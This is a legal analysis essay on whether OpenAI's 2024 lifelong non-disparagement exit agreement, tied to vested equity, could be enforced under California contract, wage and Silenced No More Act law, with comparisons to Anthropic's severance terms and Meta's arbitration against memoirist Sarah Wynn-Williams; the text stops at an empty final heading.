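# Whether AI lab non-disparagement agreements are enforceable under California law

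## The OpenAI exit agreement and the dispute of May 2024

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to make damaging statements about a person or organisation. American employees usually encounter one in the papers they sign on leaving a job, often in return for severance pay. It differs from a confidentiality clause, which covers inside information whether or not it is damaging. A non-disparagement clause can cover true statements, and opinions based entirely on public sources. Such clauses drew little attention in the AI industry until May 2024, when the press learned that OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, had told departing staff to sign a lifelong one or lose shares they had already earned.

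OpenAI abandoned the practice within days, so no court ruled on whether the non-disparagement promise was binding. Lawyers and former employees have argued about it without a ruling, often debating several questions at once: whether the company and its staff made a valid contract, which statements the law protects regardless of what a person has signed, and what it would cost a former employee to get a ruling. California law applies because the contract provides for it.

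### The events of 17 to 23 May

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen OpenAI's exit agreement (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, 2024). It barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the share in the company they had already earned by working there for the agreed time. For many staff, this was probably worth millions of dollars. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit without signing and publicly confirmed that he had given up what would likely have become a huge sum.

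After publication, OpenAI told Piper in a statement that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company saw this as a change of policy. When she asked whether the policy had changed, a spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality".

Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X the next day. He conceded that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that the company had never used it and that he had not known about it. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents that made the last claim harder to accept. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the departure letter, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement itself. Business Insider noted that on 10 April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the holding company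 that handles staff equity. Those papers gave the company wide discretion to take equity back. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier.

The leaked correspondence bears on how freely people signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI's representatives resisted when employees asked for another week or two to get advice. One man who held out and found a lawyer then received new papers with a different threat. Unless he signed, he would keep his equity but have no way to sell it, because he would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company's shareholders can sell their shares for cash.

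Executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A day later the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) also carried a public statement that OpenAI would drop the clause from its exit papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". People, most likely senior ones, who had negotiated a mutual clause, in which the company also promised not to disparage them, stayed bound by it.

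### What employees signed

Vox eventually posted three versions of the exit documents, and the wording varied between employees and over the years. The contract that OpenAI (2024) was using that spring has 25 numbered paragraphs and the title "General Release". Paragraphs 5 to 7 are a general release in the ordinary legal sense, a waiver of claims against the other party. The employee gives up every claim arising before the signature, from unpaid bonuses to whistleblowing, except those that cannot legally be waived, and keeps the right to file charges with government agencies. The contract's other paragraphs go well beyond a waiver of claims.

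A contract normally needs consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Under paragraph 1a, the only thing OpenAI gives is that the employee "will retain all equity Units" already vested, with no severance pay or new grant of shares. Whether a company can use something the employee has already earned as consideration is one of the main points in dispute. OpenAI told staff in its covering letter that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units, but under paragraph 24 the document became void unless the employee signed it within seven days. An employee who missed the seven-day deadline could sign only if OpenAI issued another copy, and the 60 days kept running in the meantime.

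In paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, if made in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date. It also covers statements about anyone paragraph 6 lists as a "Releasee", including the company's officers, directors, equity holders and attorneys, so a harsh remark about an investor could in principle breach the clause. There are exceptions for rights that no agreement can waive, including employees' right to act together under the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal labour statute, and for compliance with laws and official orders. The employee must promptly tell OpenAI's HR department about any such order. The exceptions do not include the sentence about unlawful workplace conduct that California's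 Silenced No More Act prescribes for such agreements.

Paragraph 14 also contains a promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers, vendors or investors. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as a ban on nearly anything that might harm the business, including its valuation. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee, replied that it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships for themselves, and the post now notes his objection. Hilton's reading fits the text better, since the clause lists relationships and not profits or value, but the wording is loose enough that a cautious person might still worry about the broader reading.

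Paragraph 12 requires the employee to keep "proprietary information" secret at all times unless the chief operating officer consents in writing. The term covers not only trade secrets, programs and data but also policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies". Much of this duty would apply even without the exit contract, because staff had already signed a confidentiality agreement on joining, which paragraph 12 leaves in force. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later headed research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that criticism based on something a person saw at work would breach the confidentiality terms anyway. In her view, the non-disparagement clause therefore makes a difference only to criticism based on public information.

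Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". The employee may tell lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and close family, but is liable if any of them discloses the terms. This paragraph does have an exception for information about sexual harassment or abuse, though the accused harasser cannot use it. Secrecy made the other terms more effective, because outsiders could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had signed the agreement.

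Paragraph 11 sets out the penalties for breaching the secrecy, confidentiality or non-disparagement terms. The employee owes "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no cap, and the company can seek an injunction. If OpenAI establishes a breach, it can also recover its legal fees and take back whatever the employee received under the agreement, expressly including equity. An employee who signed to keep shares could therefore lose them years later by speaking in breach of these terms. The paragraph also mentions "non-competition" obligations, although none of the numbered paragraphs bans competing.

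What remains is mostly machinery, though several pieces of it matter to the question of enforcement:

- Paragraph 18 is a severability clause. If a court strikes out one provision, the others survive.
- Paragraph 19 requires a writing signed by both parties for any amendment. It adds that a waiver of one provision does not waive any other unless it expressly provides for that.
- Paragraph 20 sends disputes to private arbitration in San Francisco before JAMS, a commercial arbitration provider. The parties split the costs of the arbitration equally, and the loser pays the winner's legal fees except where the law forbids it. Whether those terms are fair to an employee is itself open to challenge. Either side can still ask a court for an injunction.
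- Paragraph 23 applies California law.

### What "enforceable" means, and where California starts

A term is enforceable if a court, or an arbitrator where the parties have agreed to use one, will order a person to comply with it or award damages for breaking it. Whether the term is fair and whether the company would ever sue are separate questions. A severability clause is meant to keep the rest of an agreement in force when one term is unenforceable, so a tribunal might refuse to enforce the promise not to disparage and still hold the employee to the promise to keep trade secrets.

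California courts do not presume that promises of silence are unenforceable. In *Sanchez v. County of San Bernardino* (2009), an employee left a county job under a severance agreement with a confidentiality provision, then sued when the county disclosed the circumstances that led to the agreement. The trial court considered the provision void as against public policy, but the Court of Appeal disagreed. It reasoned that the county may have had a duty to disclose the agreement itself, at least on request, but had no duty to disclose the circumstances behind it, and had waived any First Amendment right to discuss them by accepting the provision. Because the promise was made by the employer, and a public one, the case is indirect authority on what rights a departing employee can waive.

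A dispute between the actor Mel Gibson and his former partner Oksana Grigorieva comes closer, because it concerned an individual who had promised to keep quiet. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, recounts that when the radio host Howard Stern asked Grigorieva about what she had been through with Gibson, she spoke of a painful experience that had moved her to open a domestic violence charity. The court found that her answer, though not a direct accusation, clearly implied that Gibson had abused her, and held that she had broken their confidentiality agreement. It saw no First Amendment obstacle to enforcing the agreement, since people have a right to promise not to speak.

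California generally enforces voluntary promises of silence unless a law or public policy forbids them. According to the Legislative Counsel's digest to *AB 3109*, a 2018 California bill on contracts that waive free speech, a contract is unlawful if it is contrary to an express provision of law or to the policy behind such a provision, even if no statute specifically prohibits it. A former employee who wants to escape the 2024 General Release must therefore find a statute or policy that overrides the promise, or challenge how the contract was formed.

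A person accused of breaking a non-disparagement agreement can also argue that it never covered the statement. *Olson v. Doe*, a California Supreme Court opinion by Justice Goodwin Liu, concerned a non-disparagement clause in a mediation agreement, reached while one party was seeking a restraining order for harassment. When she later sued, the other party claimed that the lawsuit itself was disparagement. The court considered the whole agreement and the circumstances in which the parties made it, and rejected that broad reading. The claim failed at an early stage under California's anti-SLAPP statute, which lets defendants seek early dismissal of weak lawsuits aimed at speech.

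That statute does not settle every such case. In *Monster Energy Company v. Schechter*, lawyers had spoken publicly about a confidential settlement and argued that they had approved the document only on their clients' behalf. The same court held that a factfinder could conclude that they had meant to bind themselves. For the OpenAI contract, an argument modeled on *Olson* would rest on the words "reasonably calculated to harm", which leave some room for measured criticism. Barnes wrote that when she signed, she assumed the clause could not cover true and reasonable statements. OpenAI would answer with paragraph 22, which requires the contract to be read according to its plain meaning and not strictly against either side. That term weakens the usual rule that ambiguity counts against the drafter.

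### The doubt over the release emails

OpenAI's retreat should have made enforceability irrelevant for most former staff, but the company carried it out by email. Barnes reported under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that OpenAI had "informally notified" her that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, though not from the whole agreement. For other documents she had signed, the company wrote that it did not intend to enforce such provisions. She thought the email's legal status was unclear because her agreement, like paragraph 19 of the 2024 text, could be changed only in a writing signed by both parties.

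California law gives the emails more weight than paragraph 19 suggests. Section 1698 of the state's Civil Code, which deals with changes to written contracts, leaves room for waiver and estoppel. A waiver is the intentional giving up of a known right, and it requires neither the other side's signature nor payment. Estoppel prevents a party from going back on its word after someone has reasonably relied on it. Section 1541 fits the facts even more closely, because it provides that a written release extinguishes an obligation with or without new consideration.

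The exact wording therefore matters, and it differed from person to person. One former employee quoted an email stating that OpenAI "is releasing you" from the provision, which looks much like a written release. Another had a message that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That is weaker because OpenAI could change its mind, although someone who spoke out in reliance on the message would have a decent estoppel argument. A tribunal might also ask whether the sender had authority to give up the company's rights.

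A former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email releasing them from only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms, and noticed that they still had to keep the agreement secret. On that reading, they could now criticise OpenAI but not mention that they had been barred from doing so. They asked HR for permission to mention it, and got it. This kind of secrecy made it hard for outsiders to judge how many people had been released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, and at the time of writing had found five who had publicly reported their release. Kelsey Piper replied there that she was confident the release was wide. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, and those who had signed earlier could reliably get a release by asking. Her account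 is better evidence than a count of public statements, because she had contacts among former staff and most people had little reason to announce their release.

### Anthropic's severance terms

Anthropic, a rival developer founded by former OpenAI staff, had also used non-disparagement terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, wrote on LessWrong in the summer of 2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity, and that it had begun removing them on 1 June. McCandlish said that anyone who had signed was free to disclose it and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns, though it would honour its existing obligations, for instance under mutual agreements. McCandlish also described some past agreements as "unclear" about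 whether signatories could mention them. A former employee who had left in mid-2022 disputed this, replying that the agreement expressly forbade any mention of its existence. Anthropic had since released that employee. The main legal difference from OpenAI is that a person who turns down severance loses money not yet earned, rather than vested equity.

### Five statements

Whether an agreement like OpenAI's binds someone depends heavily on what that person wants to say. Suppose that a researcher signed the 2024 General Release, received no release email, and now wishes to make one of these statements in public:

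1. *A paper the company has published is poor work.* This is an opinion, formed from material that anyone can read.
2. *The company broke a promise it had made about safety.* The promise was public and so was the breach, but no law required the company to keep its word.
3. *A manager harassed me.* The researcher is describing personal experience at work.
4. *The company is breaking a safety law.* The researcher has reasonable grounds to believe this, and learned of it on the job.
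5. *Unpublished test results show that a model is dangerous.* The results are confidential, and the researcher knows of no law that the company has broken.

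## Whether earned equity can pay for a promise of silence

The main contract argument against the 2024 General Release is that its promise of silence never bound anyone, no matter what a former employee wants to say. On this argument, employees had already earned their equity by working for the agreed time, so letting them keep it gave them nothing new, and a promise made in return for nothing new is not a binding contract.

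*Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post by a lawyer who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Vilfredo's Ghost, argues that a company can't offer vested units in exchange for a new promise, because the employee already has a right to them. Employers can usually impose new terms on existing staff, because staff have no right to keep their jobs and continued employment counts as something given in exchange. The post also objects that the terms came as a surprise, since OpenAI's joining papers mentioned only a "general release", which does not normally include a lifelong ban on criticism.

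The last step is the safest, because under the pre-existing duty rule, a party that only does what it already owes has given no consideration. But the waiver of claims could survive under section 1541 of the Civil Code even if the promise of silence failed, so that section would help OpenAI as well as people who received release emails. The other two steps depend on what the equity documents required.

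### What the equity agreement required

Staff held their equity through Aestas, LLC, a Delaware holding company whose company agreement (2023) contains the condition. Under section 7.5(b), a quarter of a grant vests on the first anniversary and the rest in monthly instalments over the next three years. Under section 7.5(c), even vested units are cancelled from the date of departure unless the holder signs "a general release of claims" within 60 days. The holder must also return any distributions that the cancellation undoes.

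The equity came with a condition, so a person who refused to sign any release could not defeat the cancellation just by arguing that the exit contract lacked consideration. It is harder to determine what kind of release the company could demand. Section 7.5(c) describes one that covers "all matters relating to the Company up to and including" the departure. A promise not to criticise OpenAI gives up no claim against anybody, and it concerns the rest of the signatory's life. OpenAI's covering letter to the contract also called the required document a "release of claims agreement".

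OpenAI's best textual argument rests on a phrase later in section 7.5(c), which requires the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". "Substance" must mean more than layout. But if the phrase let the company add any term it liked, it could have required people to give up half of their future salary to keep vested units, and vesting would have meant very little. A more sensible reading is that the company could settle the scope and wording of the waiver, provided the document remained a waiver.

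The same sentence lists three kinds of rights that the company may not require the release to reduce: those concerning indemnification, those concerning certain unpaid distributions, and those "in respect of actions or omissions that occur after" the departure. A former employee could argue that the third kind includes the freedom to speak after leaving. OpenAI would reply that it means the right to sue over later conduct, which is the more natural reading, and that by listing three limits the drafters ruled out a fourth. Even on OpenAI's reading, the third exception suggests that the drafters expected the release to deal with past events.

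It also creates a problem for the waiver, because under paragraph 6 of the exit contract the signer gives up claims over conduct up to "the date of this Agreement", which may be weeks after their last day. Someone who signed late would apparently waive any claim about the pressure OpenAI had applied in the meantime, and section 7.5(c) seems to forbid the company from requiring that.

On balance, the wording favours the employee. If section 7.5(c) required only a waiver of claims, anyone willing to sign one was entitled to keep the units, and OpenAI gave nothing in exchange for the additional promise of silence.

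### How OpenAI could reply

OpenAI could argue that the equity was conditional from the start, so keeping it was a real benefit. That argument works well for the waiver of claims, but it works for the non-disparagement clause only if section 7.5(c) allowed the company to demand one, which again depends on how "form and substance" is read.

OpenAI could instead point to access to share sales as the new value. Section 7.9 of the Aestas, LLC agreement lets the manager decide who may take part in a tender offer, how many units they may sell and at what price, so staff had no firm right to sell. A promise of access would be worth a lot, and contract law does not require the two sides of a bargain to have equal value. But the 2024 General Release contains no such promise. Paragraph 1a mentions only the retained units, paragraph 19 makes the document the entire agreement on its subject, and in paragraph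 16 both sides declare that they relied on no outside statement. A contract that expressly offered access to sales would be harder to attack.

A mutual promise would also count as consideration. Vilfredo's Ghost named mutual non-disparagement as the "trick" a company could use to make the clause enforceable. The people OpenAI did not release in May 2024 had mutual clauses, so they have the weakest argument that consideration was lacking. The standard contract contains no mutual non-disparagement promise, but under paragraph 20 OpenAI gives up its right to take most disputes to court, and it could argue that this promise to arbitrate is enough. Paragraph 2 leaves some room for that argument because it describes the units as the entire "monetary" consideration, which does not rule out other kinds. Still, it would be odd to treat a shared arbitration clause as the consideration for lifelong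 silence when paragraph 1 sets out the consideration and does not mention arbitration.

Paragraph 2 also calls the arrangement an "accord and satisfaction", meaning a settlement. Giving up a position in a genuine dispute can count as consideration, so OpenAI would have a better case against someone who had argued with the company over the units and then compromised. Most people who resigned had no dispute with OpenAI about their equity before they received the exit papers.

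If the consideration argument succeeds, paragraph 14 can't be enforced against any of the researcher's five statements, including those about the poor paper and the broken promise. The argument helps much less with the unpublished test results, because the researcher agreed on joining to keep such information confidential, and the job itself was consideration for that promise.

### What lawyers said in 2024

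Vilfredo's Ghost took the strongest public position, calling the agreement "completely unenforceable". The lawyer was not licensed in California or Delaware, had not seen the contracts, and had not researched state law. One caveat was that OpenAI's documents might define "general release" unusually, but the definition in section 7.5(c) is close to the ordinary one, apart from the words about form and substance. The other was that OpenAI might have offered something extra in return for signing, but the standard contract offers nothing significant. The documents therefore mostly support the opinion.

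A promise that fails for lack of consideration still fails after it is signed. It is therefore hard to see why Vilfredo's Ghost thought that people who had already signed "might be screwed", while those who had not could probably keep both their units and their freedom to speak. Signing does make a practical difference, because it gives OpenAI a document to sue on and an argument to use in settlement talks.

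Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Kelsey Piper that a threat to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". That is a judgement about OpenAI's conduct, and it doesn't establish whether a signed agreement would be binding.

In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Beth Barnes reported the broadest conclusion from anyone who had taken legal advice. She understood from recent advice that "the whole agreement is unlikely to be enforceable", especially on a strict reading of the non-disparagement clause. She did not name the lawyer or give the reasons, so readers cannot tell whether the advice rested on consideration, a statute or something else. Barnes had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before. She added that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be against OpenAI's interests, which is a reason to expect no lawsuit whether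 or not the clause is valid.

A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* guessed that a California employment lawyer would charge in the low thousands of dollars for a legal opinion, and more for advice thorough enough to rely on when risking a large liability. For someone with millions at stake, the seven-day deadline was probably a bigger obstacle than the fee.

### Whether the units are wages

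California wage law could strengthen the employee's case, because employers and staff cannot contract out of it. The leading decision on stock is the Supreme Court of California's *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009). Schachter, a stockbroker, chose to take 5 per cent of his pay as discounted company stock, which he would forfeit if he resigned within two years. He resigned before then, lost both the stock and the pay he had put into it, and sued. The court agreed that the restricted stock was a wage, as are bonuses and profit-sharing plans. But it ruled against Schachter because employees earn incentive pay only when they meet its conditions, and he had not stayed for two years.

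OpenAI's staff can use much of this. Their units gave them a share of profits as part of their pay, and those with vested units had, unlike Schachter, stayed long enough. If the units were earned wages, section 219 of the Labor Code would void an agreement to give them up. Section 221, which forbids an employer to take back wages it has paid, would also cast doubt on the clawback in paragraph 11. And since the employee would already be legally entitled to the units, letting the employee keep them could not be consideration for a promise of silence.

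OpenAI would stress a different passage, in which the court said that a plan's own terms determine who is eligible for incentive pay. It would argue that if those terms required a signed release, nobody had fully earned the units until they signed. It could add that the Supreme Court of California had ruled against the forfeiture of vested vacation pay, which has its own statute, but declined to extend that ruling to voluntary incentive plans.

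The same opinion contains two good answers to this. The court described incentive pay as an inducement to "efficient and faithful service", and a release signed by a departing employee induces no service. The court also referred to the principle that one party to a contract may not prevent the other from completing it. OpenAI would have done something close to that if it refused a plain waiver and accepted only one that included a promise of silence. The wage argument is therefore respectable, but *Schachter* concerned unvested stock, and a court would have to extend it to cover vested units that lapse because the holder did not sign a release.

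OpenAI might also try to avoid California law for this part of the dispute. Paragraph 23 of the exit contract applies California law, but the power to cancel units comes from a Delaware company's agreement. Delaware law usually governs relations between such a company and its members, and it gives them wide freedom to agree on harsh terms. The pages of the agreement that Vox published contain no choice-of-law clause. A California employee would reply that the units were pay for work, and that a company cannot avoid the state's wage statutes by paying people through a Delaware entity. This question would matter most to someone who had refused to sign and lost units as a result. Against someone who signed and later spoke, OpenAI would be relying on the exit contract, which explicitly applies California law.

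### Pressure and one-sided terms

Even if OpenAI did give consideration, a former employee could argue that the company obtained the signature unfairly, for example through duress. Duress generally requires a wrongful threat that leaves a person no reasonable alternative. A threat to cancel units could qualify if the company had no right to cancel them, but the argument would be much harder to make if section 7.5(c) gave it that right, so it depends partly on the same disputed wording. In paragraph 9 of the contract, employees confirmed that they were signing voluntarily, without duress, and that they had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. This weakens the duress argument but doesn't defeat it, since a person who signs under duress will sign that paragraph along with the rest.

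Unconscionability is a related defence for contracts too unfair for a court to enforce. California courts consider whether oppression or surprise played a part in making the contract, and how one-sided its terms are. They normally require some of both, but a lot of one can make up for less of the other.

The seven-day deadline, OpenAI's resistance to extending it, and a document title that suggested an ordinary waiver point to oppression or surprise. Vilfredo's Ghost was sceptical of a related argument, that staff had no realistic chance to negotiate, because most OpenAI employees probably had enough bargaining power. This is a fair point about people negotiating a job offer, but it is less persuasive about departing employees, whose unsold equity the company could threaten. Under the terms, the employee promises lifelong silence and faces uncapped damages and the loss of equity, while OpenAI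 makes no promise of silence.

The arbitration terms add to the imbalance. Paragraph 21 repeats paragraph 20's rule that the loser pays both sides' legal fees, but omits the exception for cases where the law forbids this. It also makes the loser pay all the arbitration costs, which the parties would otherwise split. An employee who asked for a ruling that the clause was void, and lost, could therefore owe all the arbitration costs and both sides' legal fees. A company can absorb such a loss far more easily than one person can, even though the terms apply to both.

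Winning on this point might not free the employee to speak. Because of the severability clause, a tribunal could strike out the cost terms alone, which would make the dispute cheaper for the employee but leave the promise in place. To get rid of the promise, the employee would have to show that paragraph 14 was unconscionable, or that unfairness ran through the whole contract.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

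Meta has enforced a promise of this kind against a former executive, under a contract with much clearer consideration. Sarah Wynn-Williams was director of global public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company fired her in 2017. That September, she signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a highly critical memoir, and Meta began arbitration.

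Five days after Meta filed, emergency arbitrator Nicholas Gowen temporarily barred her from promoting the book. He ruled after a hearing she did not attend, and found that Meta would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" (Insurance Journal, 2025). She later alleged in a complaint, according to PPC Land, that Meta had sent notice to an email address she had not used in years. Gowen also found that Meta had "established a likelihood of success on the merits" of its contract claim, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. He was predicting the outcome after hearing only one side, so his finding carries little weight as authority on whether such clauses are valid. KQED also reported that labour experts expected Meta's effort to fail.

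According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta argued at a federal court hearing on 20 August 2026 that Wynn-Williams had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. If the payout was severance that Meta did not already owe her, she received new money for signing, which the 2024 General Release does not provide.

Her challenge therefore relies on other grounds. In June 2026, she asked a federal court in California to cancel the emergency order and halt the arbitration (Wynn-Williams, 2026, *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). She argues that the order exceeds the arbitrator's authority and violates the First Amendment by restraining speech before anyone has decided whether the speech was unlawful. That argument has to overcome the reasoning in the Gibson case, where the court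 held that people have a right to promise not to speak, although she objects partly to the order's timing and breadth and not only to the promise.

In her motion, Sarah Wynn-Williams also invokes a federal statute that limits forced arbitration of disputes related to sexual harassment, which she says she suffered at Meta. She argues that Meta must honour its 2018 public commitment to stop forcing such claims into arbitration. Meta called that change "the right thing to do", according to her lawyers' announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026). In her lawsuit, she separately claims that she signed the severance agreement under duress, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta says that her book contains false accusations and that it fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

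The sums are large enough to frighten most people. Meta is seeking $50,000 for each violation, so sixteen violations would cost her more than the whole payout. PPC Land reports that Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages and a share of the book's proceeds, and that in March 2026 it asked for sanctions of another $1,500 per violation. OpenAI's contract sets no fixed damages for a breach, so the company would have to prove its losses. But for someone who still holds valuable units, the clawback could be worse than Meta's demand.

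In early December 2026, almost 21 months after the emergency ruling, Wynn-Williams was still bound by it. *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that her publisher may promote the book but she may not. In an essay that Wilkins quotes, Wynn-Williams described stopping herself mid-sentence for fear that a word would bring another legal letter. A former OpenAI employee would have a better argument about consideration than she does, but might wait as long to have it heard. OpenAI could also use its right to seek an injunction to silence the employee before the contract's validity was decided.

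## What the Silenced No More Act protects

Even a validly made contract cannot stop people from discussing matters that a statute protects their right to discuss. For someone leaving a job in California, the main statute of this kind is the Silenced No More Act, or SB 331, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2021. Its rules on exit contracts are in section 12964.5 of the California Government Code, part of the state's principal law against workplace discrimination. The legislature had not amended them again by April 2026. The rules apply regardless of the consideration an employer offers, so it generally cannot buy a departing employee's silence about unlawful acts in the workplace.

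### The law before 2022

The legislature passed the first version of section 12964.5 in 2018, in response to the MeToo movement. It barred employers from requiring people to stay silent about unlawful acts in order to get or keep a job, or to receive a raise or bonus. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), an analysis of SB 331, pointed out that the 2018 law did not necessarily stop employers from using severance agreements to silence departing employees, because those agreements depend on the job ending.

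SB 331 filled the gap by adding subdivision (b), which covers separation agreements. The subdivision applies to agreements made on or after 1 January 2022, according to Loeb & Loeb's *California law expands restriction on employers use of nondisclosure* (2021), a law firm's note. It therefore does not cover anyone who signed OpenAI's exit papers before that date, including people who left after the company introduced the equity provision in 2019.

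People who signed earlier could try to rely on the 2018 wording, but it fits their facts poorly. OpenAI offered people who had resigned only units that they had already earned, not more employment or a bonus. The wording fit better in *Marcie Hamilton v. Juul Labs, Inc.*, in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed a claim based on section 12964.5 to proceed. Juul, an e-cigarette company, had offered Hamilton a bonus and another 18 days of employment, until her first shares vested, if she signed a severance agreement.

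SB 331 also amended section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which voids settlement terms that hide facts about harassment, discrimination or related retaliation, but only once someone has filed a claim in court or with an agency. The 2024 General Release opens with a statement that the parties have agreed to settle all the employee's claims, but that statement doesn't make section 1001 apply to someone who resigned without filing a claim.

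### The rules for separation agreements

The California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), the enacted text of SB 331, applies subdivision (b) to "any agreement related to an employee's separation from employment". That plainly describes OpenAI's contract. Under (b)(1)(A), an employer breaks the law by including a provision that prohibits the disclosure of information about unlawful acts in the workplace, even if the employer never enforces it.

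Under (b)(1)(B), any non-disparagement or other provision that restricts disclosure of information about "conditions in the workplace" must also contain, "in substantial form", a prescribed sentence. It states that nothing in the agreement prevents employees from discussing or disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment, discrimination or any other conduct they have reason to believe is unlawful. A provision that violates either rule is unenforceable under subdivision (b)(2).

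Subdivision (b)(3) still allows employers to ask for a general release of claims. Subdivision (b)(4) requires them to tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and to allow a reasonable time, at least five business days, to do so.

Subdivision (c) protects information about conduct that the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" is unlawful, so an employee who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is still protected. The bill originally covered "potentially unlawful" acts. Opponents objected, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that "pretty much any conduct" is potentially unlawful. The replacement wording comes from the state's whistleblower statute.

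The remaining subdivisions set out the exceptions:

- Subdivision (d) exempts a negotiated settlement of a discrimination or harassment claim that the employee has already filed, even if only through the company's internal complaint process. The settlement must be voluntary and informed, must give the employee something of value, and must allow a chance to retain a lawyer.
- Subdivision (e) lets the parties keep the amount of a severance payment secret.
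- Subdivision (f) lets an employer protect trade secrets, proprietary information and "confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace".

Under the first exception, someone who complained internally about harassment and then negotiated a settlement might validly promise silence. Section 1001 would not help them because nobody had filed a claim with a court or agency. OpenAI could not easily use this exception for its standard contract because most people who resigned had no such complaint to settle. The exception also requires the company to give something of value, and vested units might not qualify, just as they might not count as consideration under the ordinary rule.

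### The missing sentence

The 2024 General Release does not contain the prescribed sentence, although its exceptions for government agencies, non-waivable rights and sexual harassment provide some of the same protection. The harassment exception is in the secrecy paragraph, but its wording covers the whole agreement, so it also limits the non-disparagement clause.

Employees would not learn from any of these exceptions that they may speak publicly about race discrimination or about a manager who falsifies safety records. An exception limited to sexual harassment resembles California's 2018 laws, which dealt mainly with sexual harassment and sex discrimination, so OpenAI may simply have failed to update an old form.

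On a plain reading of the two texts, the contract violates (b)(1)(B). OpenAI could reply that it didn't need to include the sentence, because paragraph 14 doesn't mention workplace conditions. The paragraph bans derogatory statements made in a way calculated to harm the company, and OpenAI might argue that this restricts hostility rather than information. But a public statement that a manager harasses staff is derogatory, and its truth would be no defence to a breach of contract claim.

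The California Civil Rights Department, which enforces the law, also reads it broadly. *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022) gives an example of an unlawful clause: a former employee's promise not to make any statement "that would cause harm or embarrassment to the Company". That clause doesn't mention the workplace either. It is somewhat broader than OpenAI's, which covers only statements that are disparaging and calculated to do harm. The department also states that its guidance creates no legal rights. Still, the example makes it hard to argue that a general ban on criticism falls outside the rule. Paragraph 12 falls more clearly within it, because it expressly restricts information about policies, staffing and practices.

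OpenAI's better reply is that paragraph 14 already contains the substance of the sentence. If nobody can waive the right to disclose unlawful acts, a clause preserving all rights that "cannot be waived by agreement" must preserve that one. The Supreme Court of California gave this kind of argument some support in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), where it held that a release of "any and all" claims did not cover claims that the law forbids employees to waive, because courts should interpret a contract as lawful where they reasonably can. In its first ruling in the Juul case, the federal court used the same principle to read a very broad confidentiality clause as covering only proprietary information. It relied partly on a term applying California law, and OpenAI's contract has such a term too.

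This principle could save paragraph 14 from violating (b)(1)(A), because a clause that preserves the right to disclose unlawful acts does not prohibit their disclosure. It is much less convincing as an answer to (b)(1)(B), which requires notice of that right in the contract. Employees learn nothing from paragraph 14 unless they already know which rights an agreement cannot waive. The legislature would hardly have needed to prescribe a sentence if a general clause were enough, since courts applying *Edwards* would often read the same limit into a contract that didn't mention it. The Senate committee also warned that even "a legally infirm non-disparagement clause" can deter people from coming forward, and a plain notice helps prevent that.

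An employer's behaviour can also lead a court to read a confidentiality clause as unlawful. In her amended complaint against Juul, Hamilton alleged that executives told staff not to talk to the press and ran drills in hiding evidence from inspectors. In January 2021, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided that these allegations, if true, would allow it to read the confidentiality clause as an unlawful ban on whistleblowing. The evidence against OpenAI is weaker on this point, because the leaked letters show the company pressing people to sign, not using the contract to hide illegal conduct.

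### How much of the contract would fail

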